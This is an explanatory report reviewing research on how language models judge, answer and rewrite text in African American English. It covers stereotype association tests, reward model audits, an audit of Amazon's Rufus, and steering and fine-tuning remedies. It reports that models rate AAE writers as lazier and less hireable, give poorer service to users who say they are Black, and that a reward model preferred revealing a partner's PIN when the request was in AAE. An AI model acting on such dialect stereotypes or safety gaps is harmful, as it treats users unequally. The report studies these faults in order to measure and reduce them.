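Tool A responds to the errors. Tool B makes three extra grammar comments to an English learner who has made few mistakes, which suggests that it is responding to the label "English learner". It would still be reasonable for Tool A to explain each rule more fully to the English learner.

The tester should record what the comments ask for separately from how they are worded. One way is to write essays with known weaknesses, such as an unsupported claim, a confusing paragraph and a missing counterargument. Teachers who don't know how the prompt described the student then check which weaknesses the comments mention. When the prompt says the student has a learning disability, a tool that raises all three weaknesses in shorter sentences has adapted its wording, while one that mentions only the confusing paragraph may be applying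 a lower standard.

The tester should expect the tool to suggest the same changes to an essay whatever the student's stated race, because being Black or Hispanic does not imply any particular weakness in writing. A student who wants to connect an essay to her family or culture can say so, and the tool can help her. The test could then compare the tool's responses to students of different races who make the same request.

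When a student's disability is stated, one set of comments may not be enough to show whether the tool is biased. A teacher might sensibly ask the student to fix a confusing paragraph first and leave the missing counterargument for later. The tester can allow for this by submitting a second draft in which the paragraph is clear but the counterargument is still missing. If the tool was only leaving the harder request for later, it should now ask for the counterargument, whether or not the prompt mentions a learning disability.

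## How language models judge and answer writing in African American English

If Keisha writes her self-assessment in African American English (AAE), a writing aid may associate her with stereotypes about Black Americans without being told that she is Black. The grammar of a sentence like "I be checking in with my clients" may be enough, and masking her name would leave the grammar unchanged.

### The matched guise method

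Linguists measured people's reactions to dialects long before language models existed. In a matched guise experiment, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' intelligence, honesty or other traits. In the strictest version, the same person makes both recordings, so different voices cannot explain different ratings. In one experiment, listeners who heard a Black speaker give an alibi judged the speaker more criminal and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in Standard American English (SAE).

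Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), traces the original method to a 1960 study by Lambert and colleagues.

The researchers replaced the recordings with tweets. They put a tweet such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" into an unfinished sentence, "a person who says ... tends to be", and measured how probable the model considered different next words. They then did the same with an SAE version of the tweet. The association score for a word x is

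q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | AAE text i) / P(x | SAE text i) ]

where n is the number of pairs and P is the probability of x after the sentence containing that text. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after one AAE tweet and 1 per cent after its SAE version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. If "lazy" is equally probable after both versions of a second tweet, that pair contributes 0, and the average is about 0.35. A positive score means that the model associates the word more with AAE, and a negative score means that it associates the word more with SAE.

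The main test used 2,019 pairs. It also used several versions of the unfinished sentence, because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answer. A second test used unrelated AAE and SAE tweets. This is more realistic, since people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things, but it means that either topic or dialect could cause a difference in the answers. Both tests gave similar results.

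Harvey and colleagues criticised these tweet pairs for differences in formality and swearing, which may have inflated the scores. Those differences are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of AAE individually, including "ain't" and the habitual "be", and each one evoked the stereotypes. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so the models were not simply reacting to any non-standard text.

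### Traits, jobs and criminal judgments

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys beginning in 1933 in which Americans chose the five words that best described an ethnic group. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. On average, the models' adjectives for AAE speakers were more negative than those for African Americans in any of the surveys.

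The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was -0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5 per cent less probable after an AAE text. A small drop for every job could partly mean that the model was less certain what kind of word came next, so the order of the jobs is more informative. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest association with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. The association with AAE accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in how prestigious Americans consider the jobs.

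In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence about the defendant was a tweet presented as the defendant's words. In the first, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1 per cent when it was in SAE. In the second, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of AAE cases and 22.8 per cent of SAE cases.

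These figures show that dialect can change a decision when nothing else differs. They do not predict the effect in a real trial, because a court would not decide a case on a tweet about a bad dream, and other evidence would matter more. An association score also does not show that a writing aid would include the stereotype in its text. If the probability of "lazy" rises from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the score is 0.69, as it is for any doubling, but the word will almost never appear.

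### A bias that looked reduced

Overt bias appears when a prompt names the group, and covert bias when the prompt only implies it, for instance through dialect. Hofmann and colleagues measured overt bias by replacing the AAE and SAE texts with the words "Black" and "white". The results were almost the reverse of those for dialect. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top adjectives for Black people were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those for AAE speakers were all negative.

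To see how this gap arose, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table shows how favourable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from -2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Black" (overt) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in AAE (covert) | -1.15 | -1.03 |

A developer that tested only the first row would have seen a large, statistically significant improvement and could have announced that it had reduced racial bias, even though the second row barely changed. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice, although they were better at processing AAE.

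The covert change was not statistically significant, but human feedback could still have produced a moderate improvement that the test missed. Each figure is an average over nine prompts, and the published standard deviations give a 95 per cent interval of about -0.3 to +0.55 for the covert change. That range excludes an improvement as large as the overt one, which was 0.83. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of human feedback.

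Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about overt racism and remove it, but that common sets of training examples contain nothing that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers alike.

### Newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found a similar difference between the effects of names and dialect in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the person was hireable. One experiment changed only the name in a self-introduction, and another changed only the dialect. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

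| Question | Black name instead of white | AAE instead of SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | -30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | -6.0 | -14.8 |
| Educated speaker | -2.0 | -68.8 |
| Professional tone | -0.9 | -77.4 |

All 19 models favoured Black names on hireability but rated writers of African American English (AAE) less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected the bias that auditors check most often. A vendor that tested a hiring tool only by swapping Emily for Lakisha would find no bias against the Black name, even if the tool marked down applicants who wrote in AAE.

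The size of the dialect gaps is less certain. The experiment used only 15 introductions and 20 messages, and Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features. Whether a tone is "professional" also depends partly on convention, so a model might answer "no" because it predicts how an employer would react, though the applicant would be no better off. The drop in hireability is harder to justify, since the qualifications in the text were the same.

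Each request also contained ten texts in a mixture of the two dialects, which may have made the gaps larger. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, but had three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated the tweets separately, they rated the SAE versions as more articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate difference. When they rated both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average. A test that submits each text separately could therefore underestimate the bias of a tool that ranks job applications or compares two employees' self-assessments.

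Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In the side-by-side comparison, this increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model, which the researchers present as contradicting the 2024 study. But the two studies defined "overt" differently. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and removed the dialect text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a label to the dialect text. A model may have learned to describe Black people favourably in general and still penalise a sentence in AAE, with or without the label.

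### Stated race against dialect in a request

*Dialect vs Demographics* tested both stated identity and dialect on the same task, but measured how models answer a user rather than how they judge one. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or Standard American English. The models produced about 26,600 answers in total.

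Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright, but it often avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did this for 28 per cent of the openings (630 times) when the user claimed to be Black, but for only 5 per cent (116 times) when the instruction was in AAE and included no biography. After adjusting for the difficulty of each opening, the study estimates that a user who claimed to be Black was 7.5 percentage points more likely to get a refusal or evasion than one who claimed to be white.

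Leaving out the biography explains this fall, because AAE itself did not make Gemma more willing to answer. With the instruction in SAE and no biography, Gemma avoided the task 95 times, slightly less often than with AAE. The study calls the fall a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training, but the figures for AAE do not support that description. Gemma avoided the task only 16 times with Singaporean English, so that dialect may have made it more willing to answer. Between AAE and SAE, the differences in negative tone and in similarity to the Wikipedia text were less than 0.01 on scales that run roughly from 0 to 1.

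Like Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 study, this one found that models respond differently to a stated race than to a dialect, and that safety training seems to affect mainly how they respond to explicit words. But in the 2024 study, naming Black people led to flattering adjectives, whereas here it led to worse service. AAE led to harsher judgments in 2024 but made almost no difference to the answers here. Both results could be right, because a model can complete a sentence about anarchism equally well for two users and still rate one as less intelligent.

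The evidence on AAE is also limited. All 2,219 AAE prompts used the same invented instruction, which begins with "Yo" and, as printed, contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me". The sentence openings remained in SAE. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models answer a user who writes a whole request in AAE.

### Reward models

Training with human feedback often uses a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model gives the same content a lower score when it is written in AAE, the language model learns to avoid AAE, and any writing tool built on it may avoid it too.

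In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 openly available reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted them into AAE with rule-based software. All 17 models were less accurate at choosing the better answer in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in SAE, but preferred the answer that gave the number when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

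The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in SAE, even when the prompt was in AAE. This preference would encourage a language model to steer AAE speakers towards SAE. AAE speakers don't always object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers considered a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used SAE. But it is a problem if an AAE speaker asks a writing aid to shorten her self-assessment and it also rewrites her grammar, or if a tool that drafts police reports changes a witness's quoted words to SAE.

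The preference for SAE was much less clear in text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no preference. Mire and colleagues point out that these texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models do not normally score. Still, the strongest evidence of a preference for SAE comes from artificial AAE, and the models may have scored it lower for its artificiality as well as its dialect.

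Mire and colleagues did not train language models with the reward models they examined, so there is also no direct test of whether the reward models' preferences carry over to finished products. The behaviour of finished models is at least consistent with such an effect. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked GPT-4.1 mini and two configurations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to continue real conversations between AAE speakers. All three used less AAE than the speakers did. Gemini with reasoning switched on was the best at recognising AAE features and used them the least.

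Reward models might preserve or add to the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found, but they cannot be the original source, since GPT-3 already had these stereotypes without being trained on human feedback.

### Testing Amazon's Rufus from outside

All of these studies tested models directly. Harvey and colleagues instead tested a finished product, Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. Outside testers face the same difficulties with it as with a writing aid. Rufus runs on Amazon's own language model, has a private system prompt and is connected to product pages and customer reviews.

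The researchers started with 30 questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or reported shoppers asking, such as whether a jacket is machine washable. A program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, converted each question from Standard American English into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers then made each version less formal in three steps, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. Including the original versions, each question appeared in six dialects and at four levels of formality, for a total of 720 prompts.

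The researchers typed the prompts into the app by hand, clearing the chat history each time, and scored each answer in two ways. An answer was "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it did not have the information. It was "incorrect" if it was false or, for a question about a particular product, did not point to relevant text on the product's page.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American English (AAE), Indian English and Singaporean English than to prompts in SAE. It was also unsure significantly more often with Indian and Singaporean English, but not with AAE. Typing errors worsened its answers in every dialect, and error rates were highest for prompts that combined typing errors with a minority dialect. Among prompts with typing errors, however, only those in Singaporean English got significantly more incorrect answers than those in SAE.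 With 30 prompts per combination, the test could have missed a fairly large gap for AAE.

The clearest failure involved a missing "is" or "are", which is common in AAE and Singaporean English. Rufus answered 6 of 108 questions about a particular product incorrectly when they included the verb. When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it got 25 of 36 wrong because it searched for other products instead of answering. The 144 prompts appear to be 24 versions of six questions, so the percentages could change with other questions. But the gap between 6 and 69 per cent is too large to dismiss, and it gives Amazon a specific fault to fix.

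The audit could not show whether the language model had misread the question or another component had mistaken it for a search. To run more prompts, the researchers built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Amazon's. The copy agreed with Rufus more than 90 per cent of the time on whether to give an unsure answer. This is weak evidence that the two behave alike, because two systems that each gave unsure answers 5 per cent of the time would agree about 90 per cent of the time even if their unsure answers were unrelated. The copy had no access to product pages, so it could not reproduce the most important errors.

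The researchers also could not see what shoppers did after Rufus answered. Someone who gets a list of other jackets might rephrase the question, read the product page or give up. The researchers did not know how often AAE speakers send Rufus questions like these, either. Harvey and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of bias against text in AAE, which is a narrower claim than one of bias against Black Americans.

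### AAE made by rule or by a model

Testers like to use rules to convert text into African American English (AAE) because this takes little work and leaves the content unchanged. AAE speakers have checked some of these rules. Three speakers approved at least 91 per cent of the changes made by each grammatical rule that Mire and colleagues used. For a second set of rules, which change spelling to imitate pronunciation, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

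The text may sound unnatural partly because software applies a rule wherever it fits, while people use a feature only some of the time. De Timmerman and colleagues sampled 100 five-turn stretches of conversation from interviews with AAE speakers and looked for five well-known grammatical features. The habitual "be" appeared in 14 of the 500 turns, and 37 of the 100 stretches contained none of the five features. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more AAE features evoke stronger stereotypes. A test that puts several features into every sentence, as Törnberg's may have done, could therefore exaggerate how harshly a model would judge what people usually write.

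Artificial text can also make a tool look better than it is. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning questions converted to AAE by grammatical rules reduced models' accuracy considerably less than questions people rewrote in AAE. Grammatical rules miss the differences in vocabulary and phrasing between real AAE and SAE. An audit that uses rule-generated text may understate how poorly a tool like Rufus, which has to understand requests, handles AAE.

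Text that a language model writes in African American English (AAE) is a poor basis for a bias test, because it can misrepresent how AAE speakers talk. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared interviews with AAE speakers to imitations by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B. The speakers used the habitual "be" in about 30 of every 10,000 sentences, while the models used it in 5 to 14. The speakers used "ain't" in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while two of the models used it in 159 and 254 and the third in fewer than one. The imitations also dwelt on poverty, gangs and absent fathers. If a tester compared one of them with an ordinary text in Standard American English, the imitation might be judged more harshly for its subject matter rather than its dialect.

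Another approach starts with something an AAE speaker wrote and standardises only the dialect. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues did this in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, using 394 answers by students at schools with many Black pupils. In a copy of each answer, they changed one AAE feature to SAE and left the spelling mistakes alone, so "because you is adding 200" became "because you are adding 200". GPT-4o's scores did not differ between the originals and the copies.

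This test avoids the problems with the paired tweets. But many of the copies still contained other features of AAE, so it measured only the effect of slightly less dialect. Marking mathematics also leaves less room for stereotypes than judging whether somebody is intelligent or hireable. The finding is reassuring about automated marking of short answers, but it does not contradict the studies of how models judge a writer.

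Harvey and colleagues think the best test material is prompts that AAE speakers write for the product being tested. Even these prompts may not resemble everyday use, because some AAE speakers switch to SAE when they expect software to misunderstand them. If Keisha has learned to do this at work, the tool may treat her text exactly like Claire's, and comparing their texts will not show the extra effort she makes.

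## Attempts to reduce dialect bias, measured before and after

Suppose Keisha does write in African American English (AAE) at work, and asks a writing aid to finish a paragraph of her self-assessment. If the aid continues in Standard American English (SAE), it has changed her dialect without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measures how often language models favor SAE in such cases and compares several remedies, with figures from before and after each one.

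### Matched texts from real posts

The researchers began with tweets that earlier work had attributed to African American accounts based on users' locations and networks. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to translate each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. After removing faulty translations, they had 17,479 sets, each with an original tweet, an SAE version and a back-translation.

Starting from real posts avoids most of the problems with artificial AAE, but here the SAE is artificial. Three native AAE speakers checked 1,000 of the sets, and for 83 per cent of them all three agreed on whether the SAE version kept the meaning. That figure includes any sets where all three said the meaning had changed, so it doesn't measure how often the translation was faithful.

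The translations also changed spelling and capitalization, not just dialect. In one tweet, "it Would Hang Upp" became "it will hang up". A model may favor the SAE version partly because it is tidier or because another language model wrote it. Siedahmed and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of mathematics answers by leaving the students' spelling mistakes uncorrected.

### Separating dialect from translation errors

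In the first test, six open models labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral. If a model labels a tweet negative and its Standard American English (SAE) version neutral, it may be reacting to the dialect, or the translation may have changed the meaning. The back-translation helps to distinguish these two explanations. It is made from the SAE version, so if the translation lost the tweet's anger, the back-translation should lack it too.

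The researchers' measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), covers only tweets whose back-translation gets the same label as the original. It is the share of those tweets whose SAE version also gets that label. The researchers also excluded back-translations that the AAE speakers considered unnatural.

Suppose a model labels ten tweets, all with natural back-translations:

| Tweets | Original | SAE version | Back-translation |
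|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | negative | negative | negative |
| 2 | negative | neutral | negative |
| 2 | negative | neutral | neutral |

The original and SAE versions agree for six of the ten tweets, a score of 0.6. In the last row, the translation has probably changed the meaning, so cDGI excludes those two tweets and the score becomes six out of eight, or 0.75. A model unaffected by dialect would score 1.

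The scores ranged from just over 0.5 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to about 0.85 for Google's Gemma 3. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.83, which is good evidence that dialect affects its labels. The published figures imply that Phi-4 gave an original tweet and its back-translation the same label about 94 per cent of the time, but the original and the SAE version only 81 per cent of the time.

Llama's labels differed about 50 per cent of the time between AAE and SAE texts and about 47 per cent of the time between two AAE texts, so most of its inconsistency probably has little to do with dialect. A version of DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern. cDGI removes many translation errors, but it does not correct for a model's erratic labelling.

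### The preference for SAE

In the second test, the researchers split each tweet into a context and a continuation, then asked the models whether an AAE or an SAE continuation better followed the context. After "But I ain't doing no dishes," five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

Over the whole collection, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 40 per cent of the time after an AAE context, and the SAE continuation 79 per cent of the time after an SAE context. Four of the six models chose SAE more often than AAE even after an AAE context. The DeepSeek model chose each dialect about equally often whatever the context, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63 per cent of the time.

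The researchers also calculated a score from the probabilities that each model gave the continuations. For each tweet, it is

log [ P(SAE continuation) / P(AAE continuation) ] after the SAE context + the same quantity after the AAE context.

If the first part is 3 and the second is -3, the model favours the matching dialect equally strongly in both contexts, and the score is 0. If the parts are 3 and 1, the model favours SAE even after AAE, and the score is 4. Phi-4's average was about 60. The score grows with the length of the text, so its absolute size means little, but comparing scores for the same tweets before and after a remedy is useful.

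For all six models, the score was highest for tweets with what the researchers call syntactic features, especially negative concord, where two negatives express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". Words placed before a verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", came next. The habitual "be" had a smaller effect. The researchers sorted whole tweets by the features they contained, so tweets with "ain't nobody" may also have had more slang or unusual spelling. Isolating the effect of negative concord would have required changing only that feature in each tweet.

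### How steering works

The main remedy is activation steering. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, without retraining it.

To find what to add, the researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE contexts through each model. At every layer, they subtracted the activations for the SAE context from those for the AAE context, averaged the differences and scaled the result to a length of 1. If the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for AAE and (1, 5) for SAE, the difference would be (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0).

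They then used 1,200 other tweets to choose which layers to adjust. They scrambled the model's representation of the AAE features, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and chose the four layers where this did most to bring back the preference for AAE. When the model runs, the software adds the direction at each of those layers, multiplied by that layer's weight and by an overall strength. With a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 0.6, the first number in the example would rise by 0.3.

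The researchers compared steering with four simpler remedies. The first instructed the model to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent and judge only the meaning, and the second added examples to the prompt. The third, context-aware decoding, gives extra weight to words that the preceding text makes more likely. The fourth, light fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

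### Before and after

The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE context, in per cent.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Examples | Context-aware decoding | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
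| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 47.2 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering raised the share by 18 to 24 points, with a margin of error of about two points on each steered figure. These results come from 2,000 tweets that the researchers had not used to find the direction, choose the layers or set the strength. A vendor that announced it had "debiased" Phi-4 would leave out these details and hide how much bias remains. Phi-4 matched an SAE context 50 points more often than an AAE context before steering, and 30 points more often afterwards.

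The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair because the instruction told models to ignore dialect, while the test scored them on matching it. A model that compared only meaning would have no basis for choosing either continuation. In a separate check, the researchers asked for the "most stylistically consistent" continuation, which raised Mistral's share of AAE by six points and lowered Phi-4's by three. A better instruction might not have helped much, but the researchers don't report testing a plain request to keep the writer's dialect.

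The paper's main claim is that steering reduces bias 5 to 20 times as much as prompting. That figure is based on the probability score and on prompts that contain only an instruction. Adding examples to the prompt lowered Phi-4's score from 60.6 to 54.5, while steering lowered it to 48.2, about twice the reduction. Across the six models, steering reduced the score about 1.2 to 5 times as much as prompts with examples did.

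The starting figures also differ between tests. Without any remedy, Gemma 3 chose AAE after AAE 63 per cent of the time in the main audit but 43 per cent in the steering test. The researchers say that the two tests used different subsets of tweets, but random subsets of this size would rarely differ by more than a few points. After steering, Gemma 3 reached 61 per cent, slightly below its unsteered score in the audit.

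The later version of the paper reports the same "before" figures for 2,000 tweets that an earlier version reported for 3,000. The researchers may not have recalculated them, so the "before" and "after" figures may cover slightly different tweets. A before-and-after comparison should use the same tweets, although this difference could not produce a gain of 20 points.

### Side effects

Steering pushes the model towards AAE whatever the user writes, so it could have made the model worse for people who write in SAE. At the strengths the researchers chose, the share of SAE continuations after an SAE context changed little, ranging from a rise of 0.4 points for Gemma 3 to a fall of 2.9 points for the DeepSeek model. At full strength, Phi-4's share fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The right strength differs between models, so a vendor would have to set it again whenever it changed the model its tool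 uses.

To check general ability, the researchers gave each model 500 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Changes in accuracy ranged from -1.5 to +2.5 percentage points. The margins of error were about 3.5 points or more, so these tests rule out a large loss of ability but not a small one.

Steering also made the sentiment labels more consistent between dialects. Phi-4's cDGI rose from 0.77 to 0.87, and the other models' scores rose by 0.04 to 0.09. This is useful evidence because steering does not directly target sentiment labels, whereas steering towards AAE will almost by definition produce more AAE continuations. But a model that labelled every tweet negative would have a perfect cDGI, and the researchers do not report whether the labels became more accurate.

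### Ratings by AAE speakers

Three AAE speakers also compared the models' continuations of 200 AAE contexts, written with and without steering. They saw each pair in random order and did not know which continuation was steered.

| Question | With steering | Without steering | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the writer's dialect? | 73.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| Which follows more naturally? | 63.3% | 10.6% | 26.1% |
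| Does the AAE sound exaggerated? | 5.1% | 35.2% | – |

These differences are far too large to be chance, and the third row is evidence against the worry that steering would produce a caricature. Raters found exaggerated AAE in a third of the unsteered models' continuations, so those models probably did not simply "correct" AAE to SAE. When they wrote freely, they seem to have imitated the dialect badly at least some of the time. Dunlap and McCoy found something similar when they compared models' imitations with interviews. A model's choice between two ready-made continuations may therefore be a poor guide to what a writing aid would produce.

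The raters were three AAE speakers on the research team, who also checked the translations. The paper names them as co-investigators, partly to recognise their work and partly to keep the study exempt from ethics review. They did not help design the audit or the steering, and they were not told which text was steered, which gives some protection against favouritism. But raters who know the project aims to make models write better AAE may guess which continuation was steered. Hiring AAE speakers with no connection to the project would remove that doubt. None of the three came from the South. The paper also does not give separate ratings for each model.

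### Fine-tuning a model to give equal scores

Steering aims to make a model continue in the writer's dialect. Kondapally and colleagues instead tried to reduce models' tendency to give lower ratings to people who write in AAE. Most of the gaps were wider when models rated the two versions of a tweet side by side. In these ratings, DeepSeek-V3 gave the SAE versions an average articulateness score of 3.31 out of 5, compared with 1.83 for the AAE versions. In one pair, the version beginning "He is upstairs" scored 2 for incoherence, and the version beginning "He up stairs" scored 5.

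The researchers tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of each tweet the scores it had originally given the SAE version. Training took about an hour on 1,376 examples, and they kept 173 others for testing.

When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between dialects shrank for six of the 12 traits, including laziness and incoherence, and grew for the other six, including intelligence and articulateness. When the model rated both versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper still concludes that fine-tuning "significantly reduces overall bias", which is hard to reconcile with those counts. A caption also describes improvement on many of the positive traits, but the main text describes larger gaps for most of them.

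The model was trained on scores given to one tweet at a time, with no comparisons between tweets, which may explain part of the failure. A vendor that tested this remedy only on separate ratings could report less bias in judgments of laziness, even though the gap for that trait had widened in a tool that ranks employees against each other.

Fine-tuning also made Llama refuse far less often, which makes the before-and-after comparison unreliable. Before fine-tuning, it refused to rate 42 per cent of the AAE tweets and 39 per cent of the SAE tweets, usually with an objection to profiling people. Afterwards, it refused 5 per cent and 3 per cent. The researchers left refusals out of their analysis, so the two sets of figures cover different tweets. The gap between AAE and SAE ratings may be larger or smaller among the newly included tweets, which would change the measured bias regardless of what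 the model had learned about dialect. The fine-tuned model also judged strangers' intelligence from their tweets much more often, which many people would consider a change for the worse.

### Remedies that need no access to the model

Steering a model requires access to its activations. A vendor that uses a model through an API normally doesn't have that access, and it can fine-tune the model only if the developer allows it. The vendor can always change the prompt or have a second model check the first model's output.

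Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, tested these options on Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini. They asked the models to suggest adjectives, jobs and names for the writers of 15 sentences, each written in both SAE and AAE. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between software engineer and janitor with no remedy applied, it picked janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE sentences and about half of the SAE ones.

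One remedy was to prompt the model to reason step by step about whether it was reacting to what the person said or to how they said it. This worked well for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not consistently for the other two models tested. In another remedy, one model wrote an answer, a second checked it for stereotypes and a third revised it. This reduced the measured bias for all three models tested.

Ullasci and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and 15 sentences are too few to show how large the benefit would be in practice. Some of the pairs barely differ. In one, both versions begin "Things ain't easy", so the supposed SAE sentence contains a well-known feature of AAE. A language model scored the bias from 1 to 10, and it may miss the same stereotypes as the model that checked the draft for them. Still, a vendor could repeat this test on its own tool with several hundred real texts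 and human raters.

### Other tasks, dialects and products

Researchers tested steering on two tasks, choosing or writing a continuation and labelling sentiment, using tweets from the same collection for both. The fine-tuning study tested only the ratings that fine-tuning was designed to change. Neither study asked a model to shorten a self-assessment, comment on an essay or summarise what a witness said.

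Lin and colleagues have already built a suitable test of another task, reasoning. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, they hired AAE speakers to rewrite more than 1,200 questions from seven standard tests, including GSM8K. Almost all the widely used models they tried did significantly worse on the AAE versions. The steering researchers report results only for the standard version of GSM8K, which shows whether steering harms mathematical ability but not whether it helps people who ask in AAE.

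It is also unclear how steering affects stereotypes, such as the link between AAE and "lazy" that Hofmann and colleagues found. The steering direction is the average difference between a model's activations for AAE and for SAE, so it could contain some of those stereotypes as well as grammar. A steered model might then continue Keisha's self-assessment in her dialect but still rate her as less intelligent, or even rate her lower than before. The researchers could check this by measuring how strongly the model associates AAE with the same adjectives when steering is on and off.

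Both remedies used only AAE. The steering researchers say their method can extend to other dialects, but each would need its own direction and matched texts. Adding the AAE direction would probably not help someone who writes in Singaporean English, and it might push the model's replies toward the wrong dialect.

Neither study tested a product in use. In a writing aid, an instruction in the system prompt to use a professional tone could cancel much of the effect of steering, and a grammar filter could change the text back to SAE. A vendor would also have to decide when to turn steering on, since Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues found in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* that Black Americans want to choose when a model uses AAE.

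## What happens to people who write with these tools or are written about

A vendor could steer its model to continue Keisha's self-assessment in African American English (AAE) without knowing whether she wants that or how her manager would rate her afterwards. Researchers have to study people to find out. Some have watched writers use AI suggestions, and others have shown readers a text and asked whether they would hire the person who wrote it.

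### Corrections and imitations of AAE

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, asked 13 Black Americans to spend three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs, as if texting a best friend. The participants talked through the corrections that Google Docs suggested, then had ChatGPT add ten sentences in the same "tone and vernacular".

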